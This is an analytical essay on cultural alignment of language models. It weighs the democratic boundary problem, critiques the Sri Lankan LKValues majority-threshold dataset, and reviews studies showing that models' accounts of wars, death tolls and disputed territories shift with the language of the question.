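The study did not separate participants by religion or caste, which can divide people in the same town. Every 1 January, large numbers of Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable, gather at Koregaon Bhima in western India. They commemorate an 1818 battle in which Dalit soldiers in a British-led force held off the army of the Peshwa, a Brahmin ruler whose state had enforced caste rules against Dalits. Some other Indians object to celebrating a colonial army's success against an Indian ruler. However much information a model had about western India, its answer would still have to favor one of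 these views or report both.

Prompting in a regional language does not solve the problem in India either. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) asked Claude and Gemini for stories in three regional traditions and found that the stories were less like the authentic texts when requested in a regional language than in English. The study covered only 54 stories, and the software that compared the texts works best in English, which may explain much of the drop. The choice of languages is also instructive, because the study used Hindi to represent the Rajasthani tradition.

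### Peoples divided by a border

When a people lives in several countries, a model can accurately describe its life in one of them and still misrepresent the people as a whole. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine such peoples along China's south-western border, including the Hani, who are known in Thailand as the Akha. China's government recognises 56 official ethnic groups, whose names and boundaries often differ from those used across the border. The researchers suspected that models had picked up what social scientists call "methodological nationalism", the habit of treating the nation-state as the natural unit of social life.

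Researchers asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 eleven open questions about each people in English and Chinese, which produced 396 answers. About a third of the answers reduced the people to a single state's categories, for instance by describing them only as a Chinese minority or by answering a question about their identity in the language of government policy. The share was 10.1 per cent for GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese answers.

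Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. The researchers also asked a yes-or-no question about each cross-border tie. Another model scored the open answers from 4 to 12 on how well they conveyed those ties. Answers averaged 8.50 when the answering model got the matching yes-or-no question right and 8.35 when it got it wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then denied any connection when it described that culture at length. Sun and colleagues found the same gap between knowledge and storytelling in three more models.

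The percentages are less reliable than the comparison of scores because they depend on categories that the researchers drew up after reading the low-scoring answers. Chinese also has an official name for each of the nine peoples, which may explain part of the language effect. The result still matters for Tamils, who live in both India and Sri Lanka, and for Palestinians. Adding facts about a people's ties abroad to the training data may not change which country a model's answers centre on.

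### Why a vote cannot settle the list

Letting the people vote on who belongs requires first deciding who may vote. If a second vote settles that, somebody must decide who may take part in the second vote, and so on without end. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes Frederick Whelan's classic 1983 statement that it is a matter "of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically".

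The problem is easy to overlook when everyone accepts the existing boundary. Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, where a unionist and a nationalist can both believe in majority rule and still disagree about which population's majority should prevail. Similarly, a shared commitment to democracy would not settle whether Sri Lanka should hold a vote across the whole island, where most voters would be Sinhalese, or only in the Northern Province, where most would be Tamil.

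One answer is to let each society define itself. The economist Joseph Schumpeter took this view in 1942 and accepted that a society might exclude people by sex, race or religion. Robert Dahl, a political scientist, objected that by this standard Britain would have been a democracy in the late eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) raises a similar objection to taking existing communities as given. On that view, campaigners who sought the vote for women or Aboriginal Australians could not have appealed to democracy. The same objection applies when a government tells an AI developer that the country's people have already decided what their national culture is.

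Appealing to culture does not help decide who belongs either. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes an "affinity principle" that gives a say to those who share national, social or cultural ties. This is circular for cultural alignment, because the developer would have to know the culture to identify the group it wants to consult about that culture. *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) argues more generally that cultural nationalism is no better than democratic theory at setting its own boundaries.

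### All affected and all subjected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a company builds a model for Sri Lankan schools and also offers it online, the model's account of the civil war affects pupils in Jaffna and Galle. It also affects Tamils in Toronto whose children use the model for homework, Indians who look up their army's role in Sri Lanka in the late 1980s, and people the account describes who never use the model.

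The list of affected people soon grows without limit. Who is affected depends on what the developer decides, which in turn depends on who has a say. To escape this circle, Goodin includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which leads him to a worldwide electorate. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading but points out that the principle then no longer draws boundaries, which was its purpose. Weighting people by their stake would not shorten the list much, and someone would have to compare, say, a refugee's stake in the history of 1948 with a soldier's.

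Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, questions the principle itself. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but they are entitled to fair consideration, not a seat on the selection committee. By the same reasoning, the developer of the school model would owe Tamils in Toronto an honest account of their history, but not necessarily a say in choosing it. Miller also points out that having a say may achieve nothing. If a group as small as the Hill-Country Tamils joins a pool in which the majority decides every question, the answers will stay the same.

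The all-subjected principle gives a say only to those whom a decision binds, because people need some protection against a power that can force them to obey. A chatbot that anyone can close has no such power, so the principle gives nobody a say in how most consumer products are built. It becomes relevant when a state uses a model to mark compulsory examinations or decide benefit claims. Everyone under that authority then gets a say, whether or not they are citizens. If Israel's military administration used a model to handle permit applications in the West Bank, Palestinian applicants would have a claim to be heard on how it was built, though they cannot vote in Israel. Palestinian refugees in Lebanon would have no such claim under this principle, even if their grandchildren used the same model to learn why the family had left Haifa.

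Miller thinks both principles address only part of the problem. He distinguishes the *constituency* (the people who decide), the *domain* (where and to whom their decisions apply) and the *scope* (the matters they may decide). If only Sri Lankans shape an AI model but Tamils in Canada and India also read its answers, its domain is wider than its constituency. The developer could restrict the service to Sri Lanka, consult people abroad, or narrow the scope so that a national majority decides how the model addresses a teacher but not how it explains the civil war.

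### Are states the only workable unit?

A developer might reply that some unit is necessary and that only states are suitable. States conduct censuses, pass the laws that a product must obey and award contracts. Most surveys of values sample one country at a time. Any smaller unit raises the same difficulty, since South India contains several languages and Tamils include both the descendants of plantation labourers and the communities that have looked down on them.

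Song makes the best philosophical case for the state. She argues that democracy needs political equality, which in turn needs a stable group of people. States can enforce equal rights, encourage the solidarity that makes people willing to compromise, and give representatives a clear set of people to answer to. The all-affected principle would require a different electorate for each decision, and much of politics would become an argument over who could vote.

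Only part of this carries over to language models. Accountability still matters, because a user with a complaint needs a regulator or court with power over the company. Stability matters less, since a developer can consult different groups about weddings and about 1948 without asking them to govern together for years. Solidarity is often weak in the countries where the unit problem is most serious. Miller, who generally favours existing states, makes an exception for a state where the majority uses its power to decide every cultural question in its own favour. He thinks treating such a state as a single, undifferentiated unit fails the test of democracy.

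The claim that nothing else is workable is also too strong. The Asia Foundation set separate quotas for four religious groups within Sri Lanka, and Madhusudan and colleagues found regional differences in India with 25 participants. Neither grouping is perfect, but it makes sense for a developer to divide people further only when the smaller groups would answer the question at hand differently. India may be one unit for most questions about traffic rules, while even a single village may be too large a unit for questions about Koregaon Bhima.

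Using units smaller than the state adds the risk of misclassifying users. If a model has to work out which community a user belongs to, it may guess from a name or a language and give a Muslim in Colombo the answer meant for Tamils. A developer can reduce this risk by using communities to decide whose accounts the model is trained on, without assigning each user to one. The state can still determine where the company offers the service and which regulator hears complaints. The people consulted about the war would include Muslims evicted from the north and Tamils who now live in Toronto.

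## Setting national values by majority: the Sri Lankan dataset

A developer who takes the whole country as the unit still has to turn many people's answers into one list of national values. The simplest method is a majority threshold, which counts a value as national if over half of respondents endorse it. In July 2026, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues published *LKValues*, which applies this rule to Sri Lanka and uses the resulting list to build training data and a test for language models. They present it as a procedure that other countries could copy. Most of the team works at Tianjin University in China, and the rest work at two Sri Lankan universities and elsewhere.

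### From 51 candidate values to 40

The researchers first took questions from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, and the Political Compass, an online quiz. They kept the questions that seemed to reveal a value and made sense in Sri Lanka. Because international questionnaires can miss local values, the researchers also asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, to search the web for values associated with Sri Lankan society. This added 15 candidate values. It is odd that language models helped decide which values to ask Sri Lankans about, since the project exists because these models handle Sri Lankan values poorly.

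The finished survey was in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and had 41 main questions covering 51 candidate values. It was online for 30 days. The team had hoped for 385 responses and received 205, all from volunteers. Of these, 162 came from Sinhalese people and only three from Burghers, a small community descended partly from European colonists.

Some questions were about how important a named value was, and others were about what attitude would be acceptable in a described situation. A question could count towards several values, and each value's score was the average over its questions. Determination, education and personal growth all scored 91.58 per cent from 202 answers, which suggests that the researchers scored all three from the same question.

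Forty values passed 50 per cent, led by respect for elders (97.4 per cent), politeness (95.5) and morality (94.9). Eleven did not, including political freedom (43.1), peace (31.6), democracy (10.7) and opposition to corruption (7.9).

Muthugala and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions explains some of the low scores. They noticed that many people rated "political freedom" not very important when asked about it by name, but supported it when a question described a situation. They also caution that the scores reflect how people responded to these particular questions rather than how much each value matters to them.

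Other evidence supports that caution. *Shifting Tides*, by Peiris and Lecamwasam, analyses two decades of polls by the Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research and advocacy organisation in Colombo. In January 2024, 76.7 per cent of respondents preferred democracy to any other form of government, as did at least 72 per cent in each of the four main ethnic communities. The values survey used a different question, but it is hard to believe that three quarters of a country prefer democracy and only a tenth value it. The score for corruption is just as implausible, since protests partly about corruption drove a president from office in 2022. A list of only the values that passed hides such errors, because readers cannot tell whether a value is missing because people rejected it or because the question was badly worded.

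### The arithmetic of the threshold

If all 205 people had answered every question and each value had one question, a value would need 103 endorsements to count as Sri Lankan. (In fact, between 189 and 203 people answered, depending on the value, and many scores were averages.) A value endorsed by 103 of the 162 Sinhalese respondents, or 64 per cent, would pass even if all 43 other respondents rejected it. If all 43 others endorsed a value but only 59 Sinhalese respondents did, or 36 per cent, it would fall one endorsement short.

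More generally, let *s* be the share of Sinhalese respondents who endorse a value and *m* the share of everyone else. The value passes when

0.79*s* + 0.21*m* > 0.5.

For a value to get a majority, *s* has to exceed about 0.63 if nobody else endorses it and about 0.37 if everybody else does. The other communities can therefore change the result when Sinhalese opinion is fairly evenly divided, but they cannot give a value a majority without substantial Sinhalese support or block one that two thirds of Sinhalese endorse. Any single community has less influence than this, because *m* combines Tamils, Muslims, Burghers and others, who often disagree.

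A larger or more representative sample would change this only slightly. The Sinhalese made up 79 per cent of the respondents and 74 per cent of the population in the 2024 census. With the census shares, the two cut-offs for Sinhalese support become 67 and 33 per cent, however many people are interviewed.

Muthugala and colleagues chose 50 per cent partly to support pluralism. They argue that a stricter rule, such as two thirds, would keep only the values with the highest consensus and could exclude widely held values that vary between regions, ethnic groups and religions. A stricter rule would indeed shorten the list, but it would also make it harder for one community to get a value onto the list alone. Under a two-thirds rule, a value would need 137 endorsements, which Sinhalese respondents could supply by themselves only if 85 per cent of them endorsed it. But a value that all 43 other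 respondents endorsed would then need 94 Sinhalese supporters (58 per cent of the Sinhalese respondents), up from 60 supporters under the 50 per cent rule. A higher threshold therefore protects minorities from having the majority's values labelled as national, but keeps more of their own values off the list. A lower threshold does the reverse. Avoiding this trade-off requires counting communities separately in some way.

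Chance also matters near the line. The researchers calculated a margin of error for each value as

1.44 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share endorsing the value and *n* is the number of answers. They also applied a correction for the size of the population, which makes practically no difference with 205 people out of 21.8 million. Equality passed with 52.5 per cent and justice with 52.7, each with a margin of about 5 points. Community (46.9) and wealth (46.0) failed by less than their margins. If roughly five respondents had answered differently, equality would not have counted as a Sri Lankan value.

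Even these margins make the survey look more precise than it is. The factor of 1.44 corresponds to 85 per cent confidence, and using the more usual 95 per cent would widen a margin of 5 points to about 7. The formula also assumes a random sample, so it doesn't account for how people who volunteer for an online survey differ from those who don't.

### From a value to a training example

The researchers built the dataset from about 73,000 English-language reports published between 2009 and 2023 by two Sri Lankan news outlets, the Daily Mirror and News First. The reports cover the end of the war, the 2019 Easter Sunday bombings and the Covid-19 pandemic. The collection contains no Tamil-language journalism. In early 2009 the government kept independent reporters away from the fighting, so coverage of the war's last months depended heavily on official statements.

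GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, used a list of keywords for each value to give each report one value label or leave it unlabelled. The same model then turned each of the 46,717 labelled reports into short examples, each with a one-sentence situation, the value, and an explanation of how the situation supports that value. The team removed duplicates and unsuitable output, leaving about 150,000 examples in English. It translated these into Sinhala with Google Translate but did not make a Tamil version.

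The keyword list does not match the survey's results. It has 47 headings instead of 40, and all eleven failed values appear in it. Eight of them, including peace and political freedom, are headings. The other three are keywords under other values; democracy, for example, is listed under political freedom. "Peace" is also the label on one of the sample test items. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. It may have kept some badly worded questions from affecting the models, but it also means that the majority threshold alone did not determine which values went into the data.

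The list also defines each value, and respondents had no say in the definitions. The keywords for morality, which 94.9 per cent of respondents endorsed, are the Five Precepts, sexual modesty, karma and sin, and being a good citizen. The Five Precepts are the basic rules for lay Buddhists, against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and intoxicants. A Muslim or Catholic respondent who endorsed morality would probably agree with most of those rules, but the endorsement doesn't show that they think morality in Sri Lanka means a Buddhist code. Other entries are more inclusive. Tolerance covers religious coexistence and multi-ethnic harmony, equality covers equal treatment of languages, and peace covers reconciliation.

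The instructions for writing the examples also favor Buddhism. The researchers asked GPT-5 Mini to blend Buddhist ethics with constitutional principles and with cultural norms such as multiculturalism and respect for elders. They named no other religion's ethics, though two of the Buddhist ideas they listed, karma and non-violence, are also Hindu. They also told the model to discard content promoting "anti-Sri Lankan morals" without defining the phrase, so what counted as un-Sri Lankan depended on an American company's model. The paper does not report how much the model discarded for this reason.

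One reference answer shows the effect in a case where police have arrested a dead businessman's wife and an employee on suspicion of involvement in his death. The explanation begins with the rule of law and a fair trial, as it might in any country, and then adds that the arrest reflects a "Buddhist-influenced belief in karmic accountability".

The rule that every event must "support" a value has a greater effect on how the examples treat conflict. In one, a university's administrators enforce court orders and bring in the police to deal with a student siege. The explanation given is that this supports the Sri Lankan value of authority by demonstrating obedience to the law. The keyword list also contains the right to dissent and peaceful protest, so someone else could have described the same event as a threat to political freedom, but the format doesn't allow that description. The researchers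 could have chosen an example in which the students' protest supported a value, but not one in which the police response violated a value. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the data covers conflicting norms and trade-offs between values.

To check a sample of this work, three Sri Lankan annotators independently labelled 100 news reports. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators had to be fluent in Sinhala and proficient in English, but they did not need Tamil. To check a sample of the test items, the team recruited Sinhalese, Tamil, Muslim and Burgher students, who should have caught anything plainly offensive to one community. But the team told annotators who were unsure to follow "typical Sri Lankan social expectations" and not their own preference. Three quarters of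 Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, so a Tamil student who followed that advice could easily give the Sinhalese answer.

### What the training changed

The test has 1,000 items in Sinhala and English. The researchers adapted 491 of them from questions in Sri Lankan government examinations. They produced the other 509 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and checked the results by hand. Each item has a question and two statements, and the model being tested has to decide whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable.

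The researchers tested every model under two sets of instructions. One required answers based on universal human values. The other, which they call "Sri Lankan-specific", required answers based on "Sri Lankan Sinhalese Buddhist customs, traditions, culture, and social and societal norms". This wording equates the majority's culture with the country's, although the survey included no question about whether the two were the same.

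The team fine-tuned three small models on its examples, mixed with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala. They retrained all of the 4B model's weights in one run. For the other two models they used LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small add-on. The table gives the share of test items each model answered correctly.

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Sinhala, before | Sinhala, after |
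|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.610 | 0.863 | 0.491 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.563 | 0.735 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.734 | 0.569 | 0.655 | 0.408 |

Part of Qwen3.5-4B's improvement came from learning to answer in the required format. Before training, 34.5 per cent of its Sinhala answers were unusable because they did not contain one of the four permitted labels. If those answers were counted as wrong, the model was right on about 75 per cent of the Sinhala items it answered properly, so its rise to 80 per cent is mostly due to better formatting. In English, accuracy rose from 72.9 to 92.5 per cent, and formatting cannot explain most of that gain because only 1.9 per cent of the earlier answers were unusable. However, the researchers did not train a comparison model on the general instructions alone, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at following instructions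 rather than from learning about Sri Lanka.

Aya-Expanse-8B got worse because it began to reject both statements far too often. The researchers think the training method did not suit it, but LoRA alone cannot be the reason, since Qwen3.5-4B improved to 0.790 with the same method. Yet when the team asked models to explain in English how a situation related to a value, Aya's average score from human judges rose from 5.3 to 8.8 out of 10, the best of any model. Aya had learned to write explanations like those in its training data, which always present an event as supporting a value, but it had not become better at choosing between statements.

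Four much larger models scored above 0.91 without local training: Gemma-4-31B (0.953), Kimi-K2 (0.925), Grok-4.3 (0.919) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.914). Many of the items probably require little local knowledge, though these models may also have learned a great deal about Sri Lanka. In the item labelled "peace", a colleague is spreading false rumours about you, and the choice is between spreading a similar rumour about him and talking to him calmly in private. Few people anywhere would choose to spread the rumour. Switching between the "Sinhalese Buddhist" and the universal instructions changed the four models' accuracy by at most about three percentage points, which also suggests that the two sets of norms rarely lead to different answers on this test. Muthugala and colleagues accept that most of the values in their dataset are common to many societies, and say that the test measures whether models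 can apply them in Sri Lankan settings.

The researchers did not test how any model describes the civil war, before or after training. Their results therefore cannot show whether this training makes a model more likely to give the Sinhala Buddhist account of it. The sources, definitions and instructions give reason to expect some shift toward that account, but only comparing models' answers about the war could confirm it.

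### When the communities agree

The researchers' best defence of the threshold is that it hardly mattered in their survey. Every ethnic group gave high scores to family, hospitality, politeness, education and respect for elders, and low scores to democracy and political freedom. Spirituality was the main exception, with support varying widely. If all communities endorse a value, any reasonable way of counting will include it, so the Sinhalese having the most votes doesn't disadvantage anyone.

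This defence works for the values in the survey, with some allowance for the small groups. The survey included only three Burghers, so one person's answer moves that group's result by 33 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that the uneven group sizes limit what they can claim about any community, and that a majority rule may leave out values that are important but divisive. They also say the test does not fully cover Tamil-speaking Sri Lanka, and they plan to add Tamil training data and test items.

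However, agreement is easier to find when the questions are general. The survey found that Sinhalese and Tamil respondents both value justice, but they can disagree about how to apply it, such as whether a soldier should stand trial.

### When the communities disagree

Polls that ask about specific disputes give different results. For the Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Democracy and Reconciliation in Sri Lanka* (2024), interviewers from the four main ethnic communities questioned 1,350 people face to face in all 25 districts. The Centre used stratified random sampling, which draws people at random within different parts of the population, and weighted the results to match the country's districts and ethnic groups. It also published each community's answers separately.

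One question concerned the war dead. The authorities have banned some Tamil commemorations and sent soldiers to break up others, so this is a practical matter for Tamil families. Respondents chose between two statements. According to the first, all ethnic groups should be free to remember those who died in the war. The second added that this freedom should be subject to conditions set by the government. Peiris and Lecamwasam give the results by community:

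| Community | Respondents counted | Free to remember (%) | Free, with government conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhalese | 801 | 42.1 | 55.4 |
| Tamils | 112 | 76.8 | 10.7 |
| Hill-Country Tamils | 43 | 67.4 | 20.9 |
| Muslims | 83 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| All | 1,039 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

Under the majority threshold, the unconditional freedom to remember the war dead does not count as a Sri Lankan value, although more than three quarters of Tamils support it. Even if all 112 Tamils had supported it, total support would have reached only 49.7 per cent, whereas a rise in Sinhalese support from 42 to 46 per cent would have given it a majority. The conditional version also fails, so a dataset built by this rule would contain neither view and would not show that most Tamils support unconditional freedom.

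The table also shows why "minorities" is too coarse a category. Fewer than half of Muslims chose the unconditional freedom, and their answers were closer to the Sinhalese answers than to the Tamil ones. The figures for the smaller communities could be off by several points, but the Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Public Opinion on Reconciliation in Sri Lanka* (2024), which polled 1,372 people a few weeks later, found much the same division between Sinhalese and Tamils. In that poll, 41.1 per cent of Sinhalese and 75.8 per cent of Tamils chose the unconditional freedom, and the national figure was 45.7 per cent.

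The rule can also count a view as national when most minority respondents do not share it. In 2018, 58.2 per cent of Sri Lankans agreed that the majority religion could have the foremost place in the constitution. The figure was 71.8 per cent among Sinhalese, 20.0 among Muslims, 13.7 among Tamils and 3.8 among Hill-Country Tamils. By 2022, after an economic collapse and mass protests, Sinhalese agreement had fallen to 41.3 per cent, and 53.5 per cent of the country preferred that no religion have the foremost place. A developer applying the rule in both years would have recorded opposite national values, mainly because Sinhalese opinion had changed.

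Something similar happened with the national anthem, which has a Sinhala and a Tamil version. Support for singing it in both languages rose from 48.8 per cent in 2016 to 60.9 per cent in January 2024. Tamil support was about 96 per cent in both years, but singing in both languages became a "national" value only when enough Sinhalese agreed, as their support rose from 33.2 to 51.9 per cent.

Better sampling does not remove the problem of wording either. A few weeks after the January poll, the Centre for Policy Alternatives asked people to choose between singing the anthem only in Sinhala and accepting that someone might wish to sing it in Tamil. The second option got 49.3 per cent, just short of the threshold. Among Tamils, 17 per cent chose neither statement, perhaps because they wanted equal status for their language, not just permission to use it. The Centre's question on religion may be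 slanted too, since it presents the secular option as a way to protect every citizen's right to equality. That could help explain why only about half of Buddhists favoured a foremost place for the majority religion in January 2024, while 90 per cent of Buddhists in the 2024 survey that Silva cites wanted to keep Article 9.

In January 2024, 90.9 per cent of respondents agreed that minorities' rights deserve protection even where most local people object. Agreement was about the same in every community, including 90.5 per cent among Sinhalese. The poll did not cover whether that principle should extend to what a language model says about the war.

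## How the language of a question changes the history a model tells

A model's account of history can depend on the language of the question even if nobody has surveyed a nation's values or trained the model on them. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the language of a passage helps predict how it will continue. If most Hebrew passages about 1948 describe a war of independence and most Arabic ones describe the Nakba, a model that follows each language's pattern will predict better than one that treats all passages alike. The model then follows the same patterns when it answers questions.

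Let *s*<sub>L</sub> be the share of text in language L that gives a particular account, *s* the share in all languages together, and *w* a number from 0 to 1 for how heavily the model relies on text in the question's language. The chance that the model gives that account is then roughly

*w s*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *w*)*s*.

The gap between a model's answers in two languages is *w* times the difference between the texts in those languages, where *w* is the weight the model gives to texts in the language of the question. If 90 per cent of Hebrew text and 10 per cent of Arabic text gave the Israeli account, and *w* were 0.5, the model would give that account 40 percentage points more often in Hebrew than in Arabic. There would be no gap if the texts agreed or if the model ignored the language of the question.

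For some tasks *w* seems to be small. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored the histories of five countries in English and in a local language. The scores seemed to depend more on the historical record than on the language, perhaps because the models often wrote out their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language.

### How accounts of war differ between languages

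Wikipedia is a common source of training text and has a neutrality policy. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) compares 16,058 of its articles in 20 languages, on battles from 158 wars since 1900, to see whether accounts of war still differ by language. The researchers translated the articles into English and used software to extract who did what to whom. They then used a list of verbs to score each side's power and agency, meaning the capacity to act on purpose. In "Jack trapped Alice", for example, Jack scores higher on both.

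In accounts of battles their own speakers had fought in, the Hebrew, Japanese and Russian editions gave their own side more power and agency than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave it less. Much of this reflects who won, since the gap in power rose almost in step with the share of battles each language's side had won. But the languages still differed after the researchers controlled for the outcome of each battle.

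A story can show a group as less powerful without giving it more of the blame. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles often described people who resisted and then failed, which is a sympathetic way to present a defeat. Xia and Gomez-Zara cite a 2020 study of 35 conflicts by Oeberst and colleagues, in which each language edition portrayed its own group as less immoral and less responsible than its opponent.

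Editions whose speakers had not fought in a battle described it in similar ways, with similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.9. This suggests that involvement in a war matters more than language itself. A comparison of the Croatian and Serbian editions, which are written in very similar languages, suggests the same. A small group of administrators kept nationalist revisions in the Croatian edition for years, while the Serbian edition, where power was spread more widely, had no comparable distortions.

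News coverage can differ more sharply between languages. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) includes reports on Bucha, a Ukrainian town where UN investigators found that Russian forces had killed civilians. The Russian agency TASS cited residents of Bucha and Mariupol who blamed Ukrainian nationalists for brutal crimes, while the Ukrainian outlet Censor cited witnesses to systematic killings by the Russian army. A model that learned the usual account in each language would give Russian speakers a false account of what happened.

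### Who invented the radio?

The most thorough test of current models concerns inventions that several nations claim. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues asked eleven models from China, the United States and Europe about 21 inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?") and others named two candidates. They put each question to each model five times and analysed 75,896 answers. Two of the models also recorded which names appeared in the answers, but neither checked its own answers. They agreed on 98.4 per cent of the decisions that both made.

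Each claimant's associated language was that of the nation that mainly promotes the claim. The table shows how often the models named some of the claimants.

| Claimant | Invention | Associated language | Named in that language (%) | Named in the other eleven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
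| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65 | 51 |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99 | 98 |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100 | 100 |

Asking in a claimant's language raised the odds of naming that claimant by about 80 per cent, after allowing for the length of the answer, the claimant's prominence in the dispute and how much the nation commemorated the claim. That increase would raise a 50 per cent chance of being named to 64 per cent. Popov was an extreme case, with odds that rose about sixfold. The most dominant figures, such as Newton and the Wright brothers, gained almost nothing because the models named them nearly every time in every language.

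Only 4.6 per cent of answers presented one claim as settled fact without mentioning a rival claimant or any disagreement. The language of the question mostly affected which rivals the answer included. As a check, the researchers included magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants are all associated with English, and found little or no language effect.

It is less clear what in the training text causes the effect. Claimants gained more in their own language if their nation had honoured them with stamps, statues or holidays. But Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to the invention of printing with no such honours, still gained 11 points in Korean. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language explained very little. Guey and colleagues think the wider body of text in each language is responsible, which fits the mechanism described above, but they could not examine the models'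 training data. The models also nearly always answered in the language of the question, so it is unclear whether Popov comes up because the question is in Russian or because the answer is.

### Counting the dead

A user loses nothing by hearing about Popov as well as Marconi, but two different death tolls for the same airstrike cannot both be right. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested whether the language of a question changes the death toll given by GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT. They randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a conflict database. For each strike, they asked the model how many people had been killed, 50 times in each side's language.

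The death tolls were on average 34 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, give or take 11 points, and 33 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take 12. In both conflicts, the lower figure was in the language of the side that carried out the strike.

The researchers calculated these percentages by dividing each difference by the average of the two figures. If the Arabic answer was 100 deaths, a gap of 34 per cent would make the Hebrew answer about 71, which most people would call 29 per cent lower. In a preprint with the same title, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) put the overall gap at 27 per cent, give or take 11. The published article does not explain the change. Dividing by the higher figure instead of the average could account for most of it, and the margins of error overlap so widely that the two results are compatible.

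In both languages, GPT-3.5 gave higher death tolls than Arabic news reports did for the same strikes, and the reports agreed with the database. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model gave figures for deadlier strikes, or running totals for a whole war, which appear more often in the language of the people under attack. A model's answers can therefore differ between languages even when the news is accurate, because the news in each language covers some events more than others.

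GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny a strike or describe a different event in the attacker's language. It gave 50 such answers in Hebrew and seven in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. Some of the Turkish answers described 13 Turkish captives killed in a cave by the PKK, the Kurdish armed group that fought Turkey. The Turkish answers may reflect a lack of news coverage, as the researchers found a death toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in the Israeli strikes, the Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew answers, which used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic answers.

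GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. A smaller check on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, gave results in the same direction. The closest test of recent models concerns a different war and uses judgements instead of numbers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The difference between the two sets of ratings gave a score from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian).

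The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The Russian score was close to the average for all countries (−48), so most of the gap between Russian and Ukrainian came from the strongly pro-Ukrainian answers in Ukrainian. Scores also tended to favour Russia more in the languages of countries where people viewed Russia more positively. That pattern may be partly an artefact, since a model with a weak grasp of Sango might choose middling ratings, which would look like sympathy for Russia. This is unlikely to explain the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, since both languages have plenty of text.

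### Borders and national questions

Researchers find outright reversals more often when they make a model choose a side. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, asked several models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, named the country in control 76.9 per cent of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2 per cent of the time when asked in the languages of rival claimants. It assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian.

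Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper halved the overall gap but made its answers differ by language on the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Without that instruction, GPT-4 assigned the territory to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. As a peacekeeper, it chose Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic.

Newer models still change sides on some disputes depending on the language of the question. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5, about seven disputes in the languages of both sides. The model changed sides with the language in 18 of 49 cases (36.7 per cent). GPT-4o-mini, for instance, supported Greece's claims in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. But none of the models changed its answer that Palestinians are oppressed, however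 the researchers altered the prompt.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, asked 13 models to accept or reject 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. When they repeated a question four times in the same language, the model gave the same answer every time in only 75 to 81 per cent of cases. Still, some differences matched national divisions. Answers in Hungarian often departed from the consensus on whether Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War, was mostly Romanian in 1918. But answers in all four languages agreed almost entirely that Romania's wartime regime was responsible for its crimes in the Holocaust.

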